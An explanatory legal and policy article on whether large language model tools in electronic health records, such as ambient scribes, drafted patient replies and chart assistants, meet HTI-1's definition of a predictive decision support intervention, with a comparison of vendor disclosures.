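# Whether generative AI and large language models count as predictive decision support under the HTI-1 rule

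## The certification rule and what coverage required

HTI-1 is a US federal regulation on health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services, published it on January 9, 2024. The full text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), deals mostly with data standards and record exchange. It also created a category of software, the "predictive decision support intervention" (Predictive DSI), and set disclosure and risk management requirements for it.

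The most familiar tools in this category are risk scores, such as a model that estimates a hospital patient's chance of developing sepsis. Vendors now also build large language models (LLMs) into the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians keep patient charts. An LLM learns from large amounts of text and produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is one kind of generative AI, the wider class of systems that produce text, images or other content. In health records, LLMs draft visit notes and replies to patients and answer questions about a chart. From January 2025, a vendor's duties for such a tool depended on whether it was a Predictive DSI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recounts that ONC is ending those duties through HTI-5, an October 2026 rule.

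### The certification program

ONC runs a program that certifies health record software against federal criteria. Each criterion describes something the software must be able to do, such as let a clinician order a laboratory test. ONC-authorized bodies issue the certificates, and certified products appear on a public list. The program is voluntary (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), so a company may sell an uncertified record system.

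Few vendors can afford to go without certification. In 2009 Congress authorized incentive payments to doctors and hospitals that adopted certified electronic records and put them to "meaningful use", and Medicare still ties payment to certification. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs, according to Nonalgorithmic. The main one for hospitals is the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program, and clinicians face similar measures under the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, which adjusts what Medicare pays them. HIT Consultant reported that recent additions to the certification criteria will support new measures in both programs from 2027.

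A condition that ONC places on certification reaches most American medical practice, because most hospitals and office-based physicians use certified software. In 2024, more than 99% of non-federal acute care hospitals and 91% of office-based physicians had adopted a certified EHR, according to ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*. The physician share was 74% in 2014, the first year for which ONC's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) gives a figure. CDC's *NEHRS Results and Publications* reports a lower physician share, 83.6%, from the same 2024 survey. Both agencies found that 95% of physicians had an EHR of some kind, so the gap probably comes from how each decides which systems count as certified.

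### From clinical decision support to criterion (b)(11)

Before HTI-1, the program had a criterion for "clinical decision support" at 45 CFR 170.315(a)(9). C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that the term covers computerized alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, order sets for particular conditions and similar aids. Most of these aids apply rules that people wrote. ONC revised the criterion because certified developers had begun to deploy predictive models through their products and were letting customers and outside companies do the same.

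The replacement, at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), is titled "decision support interventions". Developers with the old certification had to deliver the new functions to their customers by December 31, 2024, and the old criterion expired the next day. ONC also added the new criterion to its definition of a "Base EHR", the core set of functions a record system needs, so a vendor of a full record system could not leave it out.

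Criterion (b)(11) divides decision support into two types. An evidence-based DSI is a tool, other than a Predictive DSI, that the software actively presents to users during care to inform a decision about a patient, such as a reminder that follows a published screening guideline. A Predictive DSI, in paraphrase, is technology that supports decision-making using an algorithm or model that has learned relationships from training data and that outputs a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The next section examines the exact wording, which matters a good deal for language models.

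An evidence-based DSI must concern the care of a patient and appear in front of a user, which excludes rules that run in the background to manage beds or billing. ONC put neither limit on Predictive DSIs. Several commenters asked it to exempt administrative functions such as scheduling, but ONC refused, citing research in which poor appointment-scheduling models had harmed patients. It also gave the example of medical coding, where a coder who receives suggested codes from a model would benefit from knowing how the model works. A vendor therefore could not exempt an LLM tool merely by describing it as administrative.

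### What a developer owed for a Predictive DSI

The main duty was to make "source attributes", which are items of information about a tool, available to users of the certified software. An evidence-based DSI had 13 of them. Four identified the tool and its origins: the bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source and the release date. The other nine disclosed whether the tool used particular kinds of patient data, such as race, language, sex or date of birth.

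A Predictive DSI had 31. In a resource guide for developers, ONC (2024) set them out in nine groups. They include:

- who paid for the technical work of building the tool
- the role that the developer intends the tool to play in a decision, for instance whether it informs clinical management or replaces it
- known risks, and the tasks, settings or populations for which the developer cautions against using it
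- how well the training data represent different demographic groups, and how relevant those data are to the place where the tool will run
- how valid and fair the output is, both in test data from the original source and in data from elsewhere

A developer could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable if it had no information for them. These were mostly the items on external validation and on performance in a hospital's own data, which are perhaps what a buyer would most want to see. ONC did not prescribe any measure of validity or fairness, or any minimum score, and it wrote in the guide that the requirements were not meant to approve or guarantee a tool's quality. It also allowed the developer of an LLM that took only free text as input to state that variables such as race and ethnicity were not part of the training data.

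The rule also did not require every clinician to see the attributes. ONC had proposed that users be able to reach them by direct display or by a link in the software, but it dropped that requirement after commenters objected that it would clutter screens and constrain design. The final criterion required access, in plain language, for a "limited set of identified users" whom the customer chose. A hospital could give access to its frontline doctors or limit it to the staff who buy and install software. ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to go to their leadership and their EHR developer and say "show me the source attributes!" When ONC later proposed to abolish the requirements, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, it called them the AI "model card", machine learning researchers' term for a short standard description of a model.

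A developer also had to carry out what ONC called intervention risk management for each Predictive DSI it supplied. It had to analyze the tool's risks with respect to eight characteristics (validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy), take steps to reduce the risks it found, and keep policies and controls for governance, including for how it acquired and used data. ONC pointed developers to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework but did not require them to follow it or any other framework. Developers could apply more rigor to some tools than to others.

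The developer then published a summary of these practices, and anyone had to be able to open it without preconditions. The developer sent a link to its certification body, which posted it on the public list of certified products. Developers had worried about trade secrets, and ONC accepted that a summary need not reveal code, details of model tuning or how the developer selected variables.

From January 1, 2025, developers had to review the source attributes, the risk management practices and the public summary, and update them as necessary. ONC reasoned that models and the data behind them change over time, so a description accurate at launch could later mislead the people who relied on it. If a hospital tested a tool for fairness on its own patients and the developer learned of the results, the developer had to add them to the source attributes.

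### The "supplied by" test

These duties applied only to a Predictive DSI "supplied by the health IT developer as part of its Health IT ...", not to every one that ran in a certified record. A module is the certified product or component.

Before adopting this phrase, ONC proposed in 2023 to apply the requirements to certified products that "enable or interface with" a Predictive DSI. Developers replied that they often could not know what their customers had connected to the software. A hospital that connected an outside model might have created new legal duties for the developer, which might have had no contract with the model's maker through which to get the information. ONC agreed and rewrote the test so that only a developer's own choices could create duties for it.

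Under the test, the product must be certified under (b)(11), and the tool must be part of that product. ONC read "part of" to mean that the developer had explicitly offered or provided customers the technical capability to use the tool. According to ONC, a developer that did so took on "stewardship and accountability" for the tool.

A developer is responsible for tools that it or a subsidiary builds, and for tools from unrelated companies or researchers that it includes in what it offers. ONC gave the example of LACE+, a publicly available index, devised by academics, that predicts early death or urgent readmission after a patient leaves hospital. A developer that includes LACE+ in its product counts as supplying it. ONC's other example was an LLM from another company, provided that the LLM meets the definition of a Predictive DSI. An EHR vendor that resells such a model under license therefore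 cannot pass its duties back to the lab that trained it.

The test does not cover tools that a customer adds. If a hospital builds its own model or buys one directly from a technology company, the EHR developer has no obligations for that model, even if it reads data from the certified record and its output appears in the clinician's normal workflow. The test also excludes a result from an outside laboratory that used a predictive algorithm, because the record system only receives the result.

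A hospital that got an AI product as part of its EHR was therefore entitled to the 31 attributes, while a hospital that bought the same product separately was not. The second hospital's certified EHR still had to provide fields where staff could record the same information if they could get it.

A developer could also avoid the duties by supplying no Predictive DSI. Criterion (b)(11) required every certified product to let users select and configure predictive tools and to have fields for their attributes, but it did not require the developer to supply such a tool. A developer that added its first one after certification took on all the duties at that point.

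### Who decides whether a tool is covered

*Decision Support Interventions*, ONC's companion guide to the criterion, makes the developer responsible for determining whether a technology meets the definition. ONC does not assess specific algorithms or models itself, but the guide lists examples that would "likely" or "likely not" qualify. Certification also relied on the developer, which attested to its certification body that it conformed to (b)(11). When ONC issued its resource guide in May 2024, the criterion had no test tool or test procedure.

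This arrangement caused little difficulty for a sepsis score, since the tool plainly predicts something and a clinician acts on it. Language models are harder to classify. An LLM learns from training data and predicts words, but the user receives prose, and whether a drafted note or message "supports decision-making" depends on what one thinks the user is deciding. ONC gave examples but did not rule on actual products. A developer had to meet the requirements for the 31 attributes, risk management and the public summary only if it decided that its product was covered, so it had a commercial reason to decide otherwise in a doubtful case.

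Lawyers who advised on the rule hedged accordingly. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* concluded that generative AI would "likely" be classified as a Predictive DSI where certified developers supply it and people use it to support decisions. That reading gets the practical result right but combines two questions, whether a tool meets the definition and whether a certified developer supplies it. ONC insisted in the rule that the definition does not depend on who develops the tool, so a model that a hospital builds for itself can be a Predictive DSI even though no one owes any duties for it. Supply is usually the easier question, because a developer knows what it sells. The dispute over LLM tools is about the definition, and two vendors with nearly identical products could interpret it differently without ONC having ruled against either.

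## The definition's three tests and ONC's statements on language models

To count as a Predictive DSI under 45 CFR 170.102, a tool must meet all three parts of the definition. It must be "technology that supports decision-making", it must do so through "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data", and those models must then "produce an output that results in prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis".

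An LLM clearly meets the second test. It is less clear whether its text supports a decision or counts as one of the five listed outputs, as the other two tests require. The definition mentions neither LLMs nor generative AI, but ONC gave its views on them in the explanation it published with the rule, and in slides and guides.

### The wording before and after

ONC first proposed the definition in the Federal Register (2023) in April 2023. The final version differs in each of its three parts.

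| Test | Proposed, April 2023 | Final, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | "technology intended to support decision-making" | "technology that supports decision-making" |
| Learning | "training or example data" | "training data" |
| Output | "output or outputs related to, but not limited to," the five types | "output that results in" one of the five types |

ONC described the final definition as "not markedly different" from the proposed one, though it intended the new wording to be "more exacting". It added that the proposal's examples and discussion of scope "remain relevant". The proposal named LLMs, so what it said about them carried over to the final rule.

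### ONC's list of examples

In answer to commenters who asked which tools the definition covered, ONC listed eleven kinds of technology. Five were likely Predictive DSIs:

- models that detect a malignant tumor in an image, or predict a patient's pain from one
- models that preselect the order a clinician is most likely to choose from an order set
- models that predict the risk of sepsis, readmission or a suicide attempt, or that estimate kidney function
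- models, including LLMs, that draft clinical notes "and support decision making about what to document in the clinical note"
- models that route secure messages after learning who responded to similar messages in the past

The other six were likely not:

- scores that experts devised by consensus, such as the SOFA index of organ failure
- message routing that follows fixed rules
- body mass index, which is a fixed formula
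- growth charts, which describe the distribution of a single variable such as weight
- patient matching that measures how similar two records are, without training data in which the right answer is known
- optical character recognition (OCR), "used simply to make a PDF readable or searchable"

ONC excluded the first five of these because they follow rules or a formula, or do not learn to predict an outcome from other variables. ONC excluded OCR because it "does not support decision-making". It did not exclude anything for producing the wrong type of output.

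### Supporting decision-making

ONC already read this test broadly in its Federal Register proposal. The test covered tools whose output a user must interpret and act on, and tools that start an action by themselves and leave the user to contest it. It applied regardless of how much the user relied on the tool or how risky the decision was.

Many commenters wanted ONC to add "clinical" before "decision-making", and one argued that tools for administrative notes and billing were low-risk and did not belong in the rule. ONC declined, as it did with scheduling tools, and said that sorting tools by risk would be complex and would not reduce confusion. It also refused to exempt tools that the Food and Drug Administration regulates as medical devices.

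The example of drafted notes applies this broad reading to LLMs. The decision in that example is what to write in the record, a much smaller decision than a diagnosis or a choice of treatment. A clinician makes that decision by keeping some sentences of a draft and deleting others. If that is enough, most tools that draft text for a person to review will pass this test.

However, the example's wording leaves some doubt. It describes models that draft notes "and support decision making about what to document", and a vendor could read the second half as an extra condition that some note-drafting tools don't meet. ONC's example of risk models contains a similar phrase, "and are used to support decision making", and few people would infer from it that sepsis scores often fail to support decisions. Both phrases probably restate the definition. The message-routing example has no such phrase, even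 though routing messages is a highly clerical task.

Modern OCR often uses a trained model to recognize letters, so it could pass the learning test and still fail this one. ONC's exclusion applies only to OCR that makes a document readable or searchable. If the software also picked out abnormal results in a scanned report, the exclusion might not cover it.

The change from "intended to support" to "supports" makes a developer's stated purpose less important. Under the proposed wording, a developer could have argued that it intended its LLM only for paperwork. The final wording applies to what the tool does, and ONC's answers to commenters refer to whether LLMs "are used to support decision-making". This makes the test harder to apply to a general chat tool, since one user may ask it for a phone number and another for advice on a drug. The developer has to judge whether the tool is covered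 based on the uses it offers and those it can expect.

### Learning from training data

An LLM learns by predicting text. During training it receives the start of a passage, such as "The patient denies chest", and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that follows in the passage, perhaps "pain", and adjusts the model to make that word more probable. After a very large number of adjustments, the model has learned relationships between words and the text that precedes them.

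The one technical difficulty is that ONC excluded "unsupervised" learning. An unsupervised model finds patterns in unlabeled data, for instance by grouping similar patients. LLMs are also trained on unlabeled text, and researchers have often called this training unsupervised. A vendor could therefore have argued that the exclusion covered LLMs.

ONC rejected that argument in the final rule. It classed LLMs as largely "self-supervised", meaning that the data itself supplies the label. ONC said that a model learns the relationship between some inputs and an outcome, "such as a diagnosis or the next word in a string". On this view, the word "pain" in the example above is a label in the same sense as a diagnosis of sepsis. ONC said self-supervised models would "generally be included" in the definition. It added that LLMs often go through several kinds of training, and that any with a supervised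 component would likely qualify. Developers commonly include such a component by training a model on sample answers written by people.

ONC excluded unsupervised models because they have no specified outcome against which to check a result, so a developer could not fill in many of the source attributes. ONC believed LLMs did not have this problem, because the accuracy, validity and fairness of their predictions "can readily be assessed".

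This is true of the next word, but much less so of a finished document. A model can predict words well on test data and still leave a drug allergy out of a note, and two good notes about the same visit may share few sentences. ONC partly acknowledged the difficulty when it added that evaluation for a particular use "may also be beneficial". Its argument shows that LLMs learn in the way the definition requires, but not that a buyer would learn much about them from the required information.

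Removing "or example" has little effect, even though the phrase might have suggested the sample notes that a vendor includes in its instructions to show an LLM the style it wants. ONC explained that it saw no "appreciable or impactful difference" between training data and example data. The LLM has also already learned from training data before the vendor writes any instructions, and the definition does not require the vendor to have done the training.

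### The type of output

The change to this part of the definition matters most for LLMs. The proposed wording included "but not limited to", so almost any output would have qualified, including a letter. The final wording limits outputs to five types.

ONC treated the list as a limit in at least one answer. A commenter asked whether "general system improvements" that software learns from its users' behavior would count. ONC replied that they likely would not if the output was not used to support decision-making or was not one of the five types.

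Some LLM outputs fit the list easily. A suggested billing code is a classification or a recommendation, advice to order a test is a recommendation, and a summary that picks out the important parts of a long chart is arguably an analysis. A drafted paragraph that records what a patient reported is harder to place, and the rule does not define the five terms.

ONC bases its answer on how the model works, writing that a self-supervised model "returns a predicted value of that label as output". Since the label is the next word, each word the model generates is a prediction, and a document is a long series of them. In its Federal Register proposal, ONC had likewise described a model's output as the predicted value of whatever the model was trained to predict. It had also described a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates". This description can cover LLMs even though they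 produce prose, because they calculate numerical probabilities before producing each word, and ONC named LLMs in the same discussion.

The final rule also retains some of the open list. One source attribute requires the developer to state the type of output, and ONC's resource guide lists the choices as the five types "or other type of output". No tool should need that last choice if every Predictive DSI must produce one of the five. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that ONC did not expect many tools to fail the definition because of their output type alone.

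### What ONC said about LLMs

In its April 2023 proposal in the Federal Register, ONC stated that the proposed definition would include tools using LLMs "like GPT-3 and LaMDA", the models then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The definition would also cover models that analyze text or images, since it did not depend on the kind of data.

A week later, on April 25, ONC showed slides to a subgroup of its Health Information Technology Advisory Committee. The slides listed "large language models including generative pre-trained transformers (e.g., ChatGPT)" among the examples of machine learning that the definition would cover. ONC's chief privacy officer, Kathryn Marchesini, also included LLMs "(sometimes referred to as generative AI)" in *Algorithms, Certified Health IT, and ONC's Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability (HTI-1)*, a presentation on the proposed rule to a federal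 advisory committee's panel on conversational AI.

The slides are clear but add little to the proposal. Marchesini noted in them that, during the rulemaking, administrative law allowed ONC only to present what was in the proposed rule, not to interpret or clarify it.

Commenters disagreed about including LLMs. Supporters thought the tools could cause harm or bias without careful monitoring. Opponents feared that the rule would cover companies that make general-purpose AI and discourage the use of LLMs in software that saves time on non-clinical work. One argued that LLMs were fundamentally different from other predictive models and did not belong in the same category.

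ONC kept LLMs and other generative AI within the definition's scope. It wrote that it had explicitly included those "that meet the definition of Predictive DSI" and saw no reason to exclude LLMs "if the LLMs are used to support decision-making". Both statements are conditional. ONC also rejected the idea that LLMs are complete "black-boxes" about which developers can tell users nothing of value. It told those who wanted different source attributes for LLMs that the existing ones were a minimum "floor" and that developers could add more. In response to the worry about general-purpose AI companies, it limited the duties to tools that a certified developer supplies but did not narrow the definition.

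When ONC released the final rule in December 2023, deputy national coordinator Steven Posnack told reporters that the new criterion responded in part to challenges from AI, machine learning and "other types of large language models and the like", according to Healthcare Dive. His remark confirms that ONC had LLMs in mind when it updated the criterion, but it doesn't establish which LLMs meet the definition.

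ONC's later guidance was less careful about the conditions. In its May 2024 resource guide, ONC described the definition as covering many techniques, from simple risk calculators to "large language models (LLMs) and other generative AI". The guide reproduced the final rule's examples, including the words about deciding what to document. But its glossary mistakenly quotes the proposed definition, including "intended to support" and "but not limited to", and cites the final rule as the source. A developer who relied on the glossary would think the list of outputs was still open. The guide includes a disclaimer that it is not a legal document and that the official requirements are in the laws and regulations.

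By December 2024, ONC was describing the definition without this condition. Its leaflet for clinicians, *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), stated that the definition "includes large language models (LLMs) and other generative AI". One of the leaflet's examples was technology that "generates clinical notes using large language models", with no mention of supporting a decision. The regulation had not changed, and the leaflet cited the same pages of the final rule, so ONC was probably simplifying for a general audience rather than announcing a wider interpretation.

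### The broad and narrow readings

An LLM tool in health records is a Predictive DSI only if it supports decision-making and produces a listed type of output. ONC kept both conditions in its answers to commenters. On the broad reading, all such tools qualify because LLMs learn from data and the definition is not limited to any purpose or kind of data. The final rule supports both points, but they do not establish that every LLM tool meets the other conditions. Only the leaflet, which cannot amend the regulation, comes close to stating the broad reading outright.

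The narrow reading would exclude most tools that draft text. It makes two separate claims, and the rule treats them differently.

One argument is that a language model predicts the next word as part of how it works, but its output is a document, which is not a prediction. The definition's wording gives this some support, because if internal predictions counted, nearly any trained model that generates something would pass the third test, and the closed list would exclude very little. It would then be hard to see what ONC achieved by deleting "but not limited to".

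ONC plainly disagreed, since it called the predicted word the model's output and listed note-drafting models as likely covered. One can also reach ONC's result without counting each word as a prediction, because a draft offered for a clinician's approval is in effect a recommendation about what to write. This reading fits the example of drafted notes, where the decision is what to document, and it preserves some meaning for the definition's list of five output types.

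The other claim, that clerical text supports no decision, is wrong as a general rule. ONC refused to exempt administrative tools and counted message routing as likely covered. The OCR example leaves a small exception for software that changes the form of a text without proposing what it should contain. A tool that only fixes spelling or rearranges a note under standard headings might fit, though ONC gave no example of such a tool. The exception becomes difficult to apply once the software chooses what to include or leave out, because a person reviewing the result must then make a decision about its content.

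The narrow reading is therefore weak for tools that propose content, but a vendor could still reasonably argue from the third test. ONC answers that argument in its explanation of the rule, not in the text of the definition, and even there it describes the most relevant example as only "likely" a Predictive DSI.

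## Ambient notes, drafted messages and chat assistants under the definition

At a June 2024 roundtable for certified developers, a participant asked about an LLM that listens to a visit and writes the clinical note but does not "predict" or "suggest" care. ONC (2024) answered that the final rule had named this use as a likely Predictive DSI. ONC considered it "highly likely" that such a model had learned from data and predicted the next word. It added that a "key dimension" was whether the tool also "supports decision-making".

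Under this answer, the learning and output tests are nearly settled for LLMs. Developers still have to work out what decisions a person makes with the help of the text, and those decisions vary a good deal between products.

### Ambient notes

An ambient scribe records the conversation, transcribes it and uses an LLM to write a note from the transcript, often with information from the patient's chart. The clinician then edits and signs the note. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), these structured notes are eventually used in medical billing as well.

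In an invented visit, a 58-year-old woman tells her doctor that she has had a dry cough for four weeks and that she started lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, shortly before it began. The doctor listens to her lungs, says they are clear and asks her to return in two weeks. Lisinopril is a well-known cause of dry cough, but neither of them mentions the connection.

Suppose the scribe only records what the two people said. If it produced only a word-for-word transcript, its developer could compare it to the optical character recognition that ONC excluded, since it would only convert speech to text. To write a note, however, the LLM has to leave out most of the conversation, and it may or may not keep the remark about lisinopril. The doctor who reviews the draft decides whether the LLM kept the right details, which is the decision about "what to document" in ONC's example. The scribe is therefore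 likely a Predictive DSI, although its developer could still argue that a plain record of a conversation is not one of the five output types.

Suppose the scribe adds "cough, likely caused by lisinopril" to the assessment. This may well be correct, but the draft now contains a diagnosis that nobody stated, and the doctor must decide whether to accept it. That diagnosis is a classification or a prediction on any ordinary reading, so the argument about output type no longer works.

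An LLM scribe can add a diagnosis that its developer did not intend, even when its instructions tell it to keep to the transcript, and the definition does not depend on intent. A single stray sentence probably would not change a product's classification, but the developer could hardly describe a scribe that regularly added diagnoses as a recorder. ONC did not say how often a scribe would have to do this to meet the definition.

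Finally, if the scribe proposes a billing code for the visit or an order for a different blood pressure drug, it is clearly a Predictive DSI, because a billing code is a classification and a proposed order is a treatment recommendation.

Several vendors already sell scribes of this last kind. Hagen and Vecchione report in *ModMed attains ASTP certification for provider efficiency, patient care* that ModMed's scribe suggests prescriptions, common lab orders and patient handouts. NextGen Healthcare's *Our approach to AI-supported healthcare IT solutions* advertises suggested diagnosis codes, medications and lab orders alongside the note. Oracle offers coding suggestions based on the conversation and the context of care, and DBTA's *Oracle Health Boosts Clinical AI Agent with New Capabilities* mentions a further capability that automatically creates orders.

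Leaving the final decision to the clinician, which vendors often stress, may be a sensible safeguard, but it does not take a tool outside the definition. In eWeek's *Oracle Expands Health Clinical AI Agent With Coding and Chart Review*, for instance, the physician makes the final decision on which fee code enters the system. If the physician sees the tool's suggestion when deciding, the tool is supporting a decision.

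### Drafted replies to patients

A week after the visit, the woman writes through the patient portal that her cough is worse and that she woke up with a swollen lip. Lisinopril occasionally causes swelling that can spread to the airway, so the message needs an immediate answer.

A doctor might type "stop lisinopril, go to the emergency department now" and ask an LLM to rewrite this as a polite message in plain English. The doctor has already made the clinical decision and the LLM only changes the wording, so this is perhaps the best candidate for the small exception that ONC's character recognition example leaves open. The rewrite must keep the meaning to qualify, since changing "now" to "soon" would give different advice.

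Most message-drafting products use an LLM to write the reply from the patient's message, some of the chart and the vendor's instructions. The clinician can start from the draft or from a blank reply. A draft for a patient with a cough might say that a cough can take weeks to settle and remind her of her appointment. It would not mention urgency, but a doctor who sent it would in effect be telling her to wait. A vendor therefore cannot easily separate wording from medical advice when the LLM answers a message about symptoms.

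Some tools explicitly assess urgency. Oracle (2026) describes a Message Center Agent that suggests a priority of "High" or "Urgent" for an incoming message, summarizes the relevant clinical history and drafts a response. It handles prescription renewals, laboratory results and questions about symptoms. The priority is a classification, and it is more clinical than the message routing that ONC listed as likely covered. It is less clear how to categorize the draft, but it proposes what to tell the patient. Epic, a large EHR vendor, describes its generative AI similarly. In a statement to the Senate, Epic's Seth Hain wrote that the company reduces risk by "suggesting content for the clinician". A suggestion is very close to a recommendation, although Hain was discussing safety rather than the HTI-1 definition.

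### How drafts affect what clinicians write

There is little direct evidence on whether LLM drafts change clinical content, and most of the available figures concern use and time. Slides from UCLA CTSI, a clinical research institute, summarize two early studies of message drafts inside Epic's software. In the Stanford study, which had no randomized comparison group, 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts. They saved no time but reported a lower task load and less burnout. At the University of California San Diego, researchers randomized 122 clinicians and found no improvement in reply time and a statistically significant increase in reading time.

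The low rate of use at Stanford suggests that most drafts had little influence on the final reply. Low use doesn't take a vendor's product outside the definition, because ONC read the definition to apply regardless of how much a user relied on the output. The studies' measures also don't show whether clinicians who started from a draft gave different advice as a result.

More recent figures from Epic, in slides published by the UT System (2025), suggest heavier use. The reported average saving is 43 seconds per message. Clinicians also reportedly used more than 90% of AI drafts, apparently for end-of-shift notes. These are a vendor's figures, and clinicians may keep drafts simply because they are accurate. But when clinicians keep that many drafts, the LLM largely determines what a note initially includes and leaves out.

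In *AI and the Clinical Note*, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, which suppresses the immune system. The decision at the visit was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." The case shows that a scribe can put a treatment instruction into a draft even if it has no feature for recommending treatment, and that the clinician has to catch the error. One case cannot show how common such errors are.

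Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI Scribe Risk Awareness*, described how a smaller change could spread through a note. If an AI scribe rephrases the patient's history, it then "reasons from its own altered version" when it writes the assessment and plan. Clinicians may also be unable to tell which reasoning in the note was their own. Fitzgerald advised them to dictate their reasoning explicitly and let the AI summarize only the history. This is a clinician's practical advice, not a trial result, but it supports treating the choice of what to document as a real decision.

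### Chat assistants

A chat assistant is harder to classify than a scribe because the user decides what to ask. The doctor in the example might first ask for the woman's latest potassium result. The assistant would interpret the question, then find and display a number already in the chart, much as a search box would. The case for coverage is weakest here, and a vendor could again point to ONC's character recognition example.

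Many questions that look like searches require some judgment. Oracle (2026) gives the example "Has the patient ever had a rash from penicillin?" for its Chart Review Agent, which compares the request with data in the record and answers with links to its sources. Answering this question requires judging which entries count as a rash and whether penicillin caused it. If the agent answers "no", it may have missed a note. A doctor would probably ask this question before prescribing an antibiotic, so the answer supports a decision and is arguably an evaluation. The links make errors easier to find, but they don't affect whether the answer is an evaluation.

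A summary involves more selection. Oracle's agent can prepare a summary before a visit for a suspected urinary tract infection, limited to the relevant parts of the chart. The agent has to select those parts, and the clinician may never open the sections it leaves out. Such a summary fits "analysis" reasonably well. If the clinician asks what to prescribe in place of lisinopril, the answer is a recommendation, and the assistant meets all three tests.

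Some assistants find relevant passages in medical guidelines and give them to the LLM together with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The LLM that interprets the passages still learned from training data, and a tool that meets the Predictive DSI definition cannot be an evidence-based DSI, even if its advice comes from a guideline. MIE's *Intervention Risk Management for Predictive Decision Support Interventions with AI* treats tools from the company's Ozwell platform as Predictive DSIs, even though they use guidelines that physicians upload.

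A vendor that offers one chat box for all these purposes cannot classify each question separately. If the vendor promotes the assistant for treatment questions or can expect clinicians to ask them, the safer course is to treat the whole assistant as covered. The same issue now arises with scribes. The scribe vendor Abridge describes a decision support agent that draws on medical sources and uses the visit for context.

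### What vendors declared

Vendors disagreed about note-drafting tools, at least where their documents can be compared. Elation Health declared its Note Assist scribe a Predictive DSI. The tool writes a visit note from the transcript and puts the text in the appropriate fields, and the clinician can edit or delete any of it before signing. Elation's description does not mention suggested diagnoses or orders, so Note Assist seems close to a scribe that only records what was said. ModMed also linked its scribe to the rule, and a press release (ModMed, 2025) called the scribe "central" to the company's certification. That scribe suggests prescriptions, however, which makes it easier to classify as a Predictive DSI.

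EHRYourWay, a smaller vendor, classified its tools differently. Its disclosure page lists one Predictive DSI, the diagnosis suggestions that its Documentation AI Assistant can make if a practice switches them on. According to another of its pages, the same assistant drafts notes from ambient recordings, and the company also offers a chatbot. Neither the note drafting nor the chatbot is on the Predictive DSI list, and the company does not explain why. The list fits the narrow reading of the definition but is hard to reconcile with ONC's example of drafted notes.

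eClinicalWorks' *Summary of Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2024) comes closest to giving a reason. It notes that not all of the company's AI features are Predictive DSIs, but it doesn't identify the ones that are. It does list prompt injection among the attacks that it tests for. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in text that an LLM will read, so at least some of the company's Predictive DSIs probably use LLMs. The document also divides Predictive DSIs into clinical and non-clinical ones, and it counts a tool as clinical if it could affect the patient's medical record. A note-drafting tool would meet that description.

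The largest vendors published general accounts of their practices. Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025) discusses clinical predictive models and tools for checking them on a hospital's own data. Oracle Health (2024) describes a review that covers all customer-facing AI and includes a "Health Model Card" for users of the record system. athenahealth outlines risk assessments and a council that reviews critical risks. None of these three accounts names an LLM product, and neither does Practice Fusion's *pDSI Intervention Risk Management Summary*. MEDITECH's *ONC Certified Health IT* consists mostly of certificate numbers. By contrast, Epic's *AI for Clinicians* promotes drafted replies to patients, and athenahealth's *Leveraging EHR data and predictive analytics for CDS* describes an Ambient Notes product.

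| Vendor | LLM tools declared as Predictive DSIs | LLM tools offered but not named in the declaration | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elation Health | Note Assist scribe | – | – |
| ModMed | ModMed Scribe (in a press release) | – | – |
| MIE | Tools on the Ozwell platform | – | – |
| EHRYourWay | Diagnosis suggestions | Ambient notes, chatbot | None |
| eClinicalWorks | None named | – | Not all AI features qualify |
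| Epic | None named | Drafted replies, ambient notes, coding assistant | None |
| Oracle Health | None named | Message, chart review and coding agents | None |
| athenahealth | None named | Ambient Notes | None |
| Practice Fusion | None named | – | – |
| MEDITECH | None named | – | – |

An entry of "none named" does not mean that the vendor considered its LLM tools exempt. The public summaries cover risk management practices, not source attributes. Epic's summary mentions documentation inside the software, so hospital staff may be able to see entries that the public cannot. Some of the products are also newer than the summaries. Oracle's summary dates from 2024, while its descriptions of the message and chart review agents date from 2026.

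### Source attributes and generated text

The developer of a sepsis score can measure its validity by checking its predictions against which patients later developed sepsis, and its fairness by repeating the comparison for different groups. There is no such ready-made test for a note or a suggested diagnosis from a general-purpose LLM, and a vendor using another company's model often knows little about how that company trained it.

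In its entry for diagnosis suggestions, for example, the vendor EHRYourWay names OpenAI as the model's supplier and describes the training data as "broad medical and general knowledge" that EHRYourWay does not control. It calls the tool's role in decisions "informational only" and warns clinicians against relying on the tool alone. It also says that nobody has validated the tool for children, rare diseases or complex conditions affecting several body systems. It gives the date of the last update as "Ongoing updates via AI vendor".

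These warnings are useful, but the entry gives no figures for validity or fairness and describes no external validation. The option to mark an attribute as unavailable did not cover validity and fairness in test data from the same source as the training data. ONC allowed some leeway for models from published research, such as the LACE+ readmission index, whose training data a developer might be unable to obtain. A developer using a commercial LLM might have the same difficulty, although ONC's examples were all conventional risk scores.

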